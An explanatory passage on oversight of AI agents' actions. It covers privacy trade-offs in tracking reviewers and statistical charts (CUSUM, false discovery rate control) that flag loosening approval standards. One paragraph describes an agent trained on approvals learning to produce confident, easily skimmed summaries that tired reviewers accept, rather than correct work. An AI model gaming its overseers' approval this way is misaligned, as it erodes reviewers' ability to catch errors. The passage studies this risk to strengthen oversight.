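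Their second concern is surveillance, since an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance. They leave open how to balance this against the benefits. A team can reduce the harm by stating in advance what the data are for, charting the team as a whole by default, and having somebody outside line management hold the key to reviewers' pseudonyms. In the invented investigation, pseudonyms and starting dates were enough to show that newcomers were more lenient. Complete anonymity would have hidden this, so some intrusion is needed to tell whether decisions loosened because the staff changed or because existing reviewers changed their standards.

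The third danger is that an agent trained on approvals can learn what gets approved instead of what is right. A tired reviewer accepts a confident, easily skimmed summary, the approval counts as success, and training produces more such summaries, which make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible and cite related research on flattery by chatbots, but they don't demonstrate it in an approval log. This risk is still a good reason to keep approvals from a period under investigation out of the training data. The invented team should exclude its deletion approvals from the second quarter onwards, because they would teach the next agent that missing backups don't matter.

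Mitchell and colleagues argue that, contrary to some expectations, better-aligned agents would not make this kind of oversight unnecessary. Training on human preferences cannot solve the problem by itself if the people supplying the preferences are worn out, so developers would also have to check approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. Better explanations and logs would not be enough either, they argue, because a tired person may not read an explanation and no interface makes up for an overlong shift.

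Another objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works. That makes the task harder, but people might still learn it. Planted cases could help settle the question, because a team that is adapting should catch more of them over time.

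### False alarms from many charts

Suppose an organisation has 40 teams like the invented one, each with its own chart, and each chart gives one false alarm in 100 weeks on average. The organisation then gets an average of 40/100 = 0.4 false alarms a week, or one every two and a half weeks. Few organisations could investigate all of them properly. If many charts signal in the same week, the signals probably have a shared cause, such as a software update, so that is the first thing to check.

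The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. To average one false alarm per 100 weeks across all 40 charts, each chart must average 4,000 weeks between false alarms. For the CUSUM tuned to detect a fall in the rejection rate to 6%, this means raising the threshold from 5.8 to about 9.5, which increases the average wait to detect that fall from 1,600 decisions to 2,900. Teams with fewer decisions or different rejection rates need different thresholds. *Predicting the false alarm rate in multi‐institution mortality monitoring* uses simulation to find thresholds for hospitals.

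Imperial College's system covers 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at each hospital trust. Its threshold is meant to give each chart a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. With about 150 trusts, chance alone should produce fewer than 20 alarms a year, but the system generated about 90. Most of them therefore probably had some cause besides chance, such as poor care or faulty records. Cecil and colleagues note that such a strict threshold also makes the system less sensitive, so a hospital without alarms may still have problems.

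A team can instead limit the share of alarms that are false. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) applies a standard method by Benjamini and Hochberg. For each chart, the analyst calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a total at least this high if nothing had changed, and ranks the charts from the smallest *p*-value up. To keep the expected share of false alarms below 10% with 40 charts, she finds the last chart in the ranking whose *p*-value is at most its rank × 0.10/40, then flags that chart and every chart ranked before it. A chart flagged alone must have a *p*-value of 0.0025 or less, but if eight charts have *p*-values of 0.02 or less, she flags all eight.

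This guarantee holds for a date fixed in advance, such as the end of each quarter. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that it fails if people watch the charts and report whenever one signals. Any chart with a finite average run length eventually gives a false alarm, so if nothing has changed and the team reports at the first alarm, everything it reports is false. They propose a limit on the error that is proportional to the expected length of monitoring. An organisation that expects to watch for 100 weeks and accepts that 10% of its alarms may be false would set the limit at 0.10/100 = 0.001 per week. If no team's standard ever changed, the first false alarm on any chart would then come after at least 1,000 weeks on average.

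If standards are loosening everywhere at once, separate charts may miss it because each team's change is too small to trigger its own alarm. Halme and Koivunen suggest a simple remedy: add up the CUSUM totals from all the charts and raise an alarm when the sum passes a limit. This works even if the teams begin to loosen at different times. The sum doesn't show which teams have changed, so the organisation still needs the separate charts to decide where to look first.
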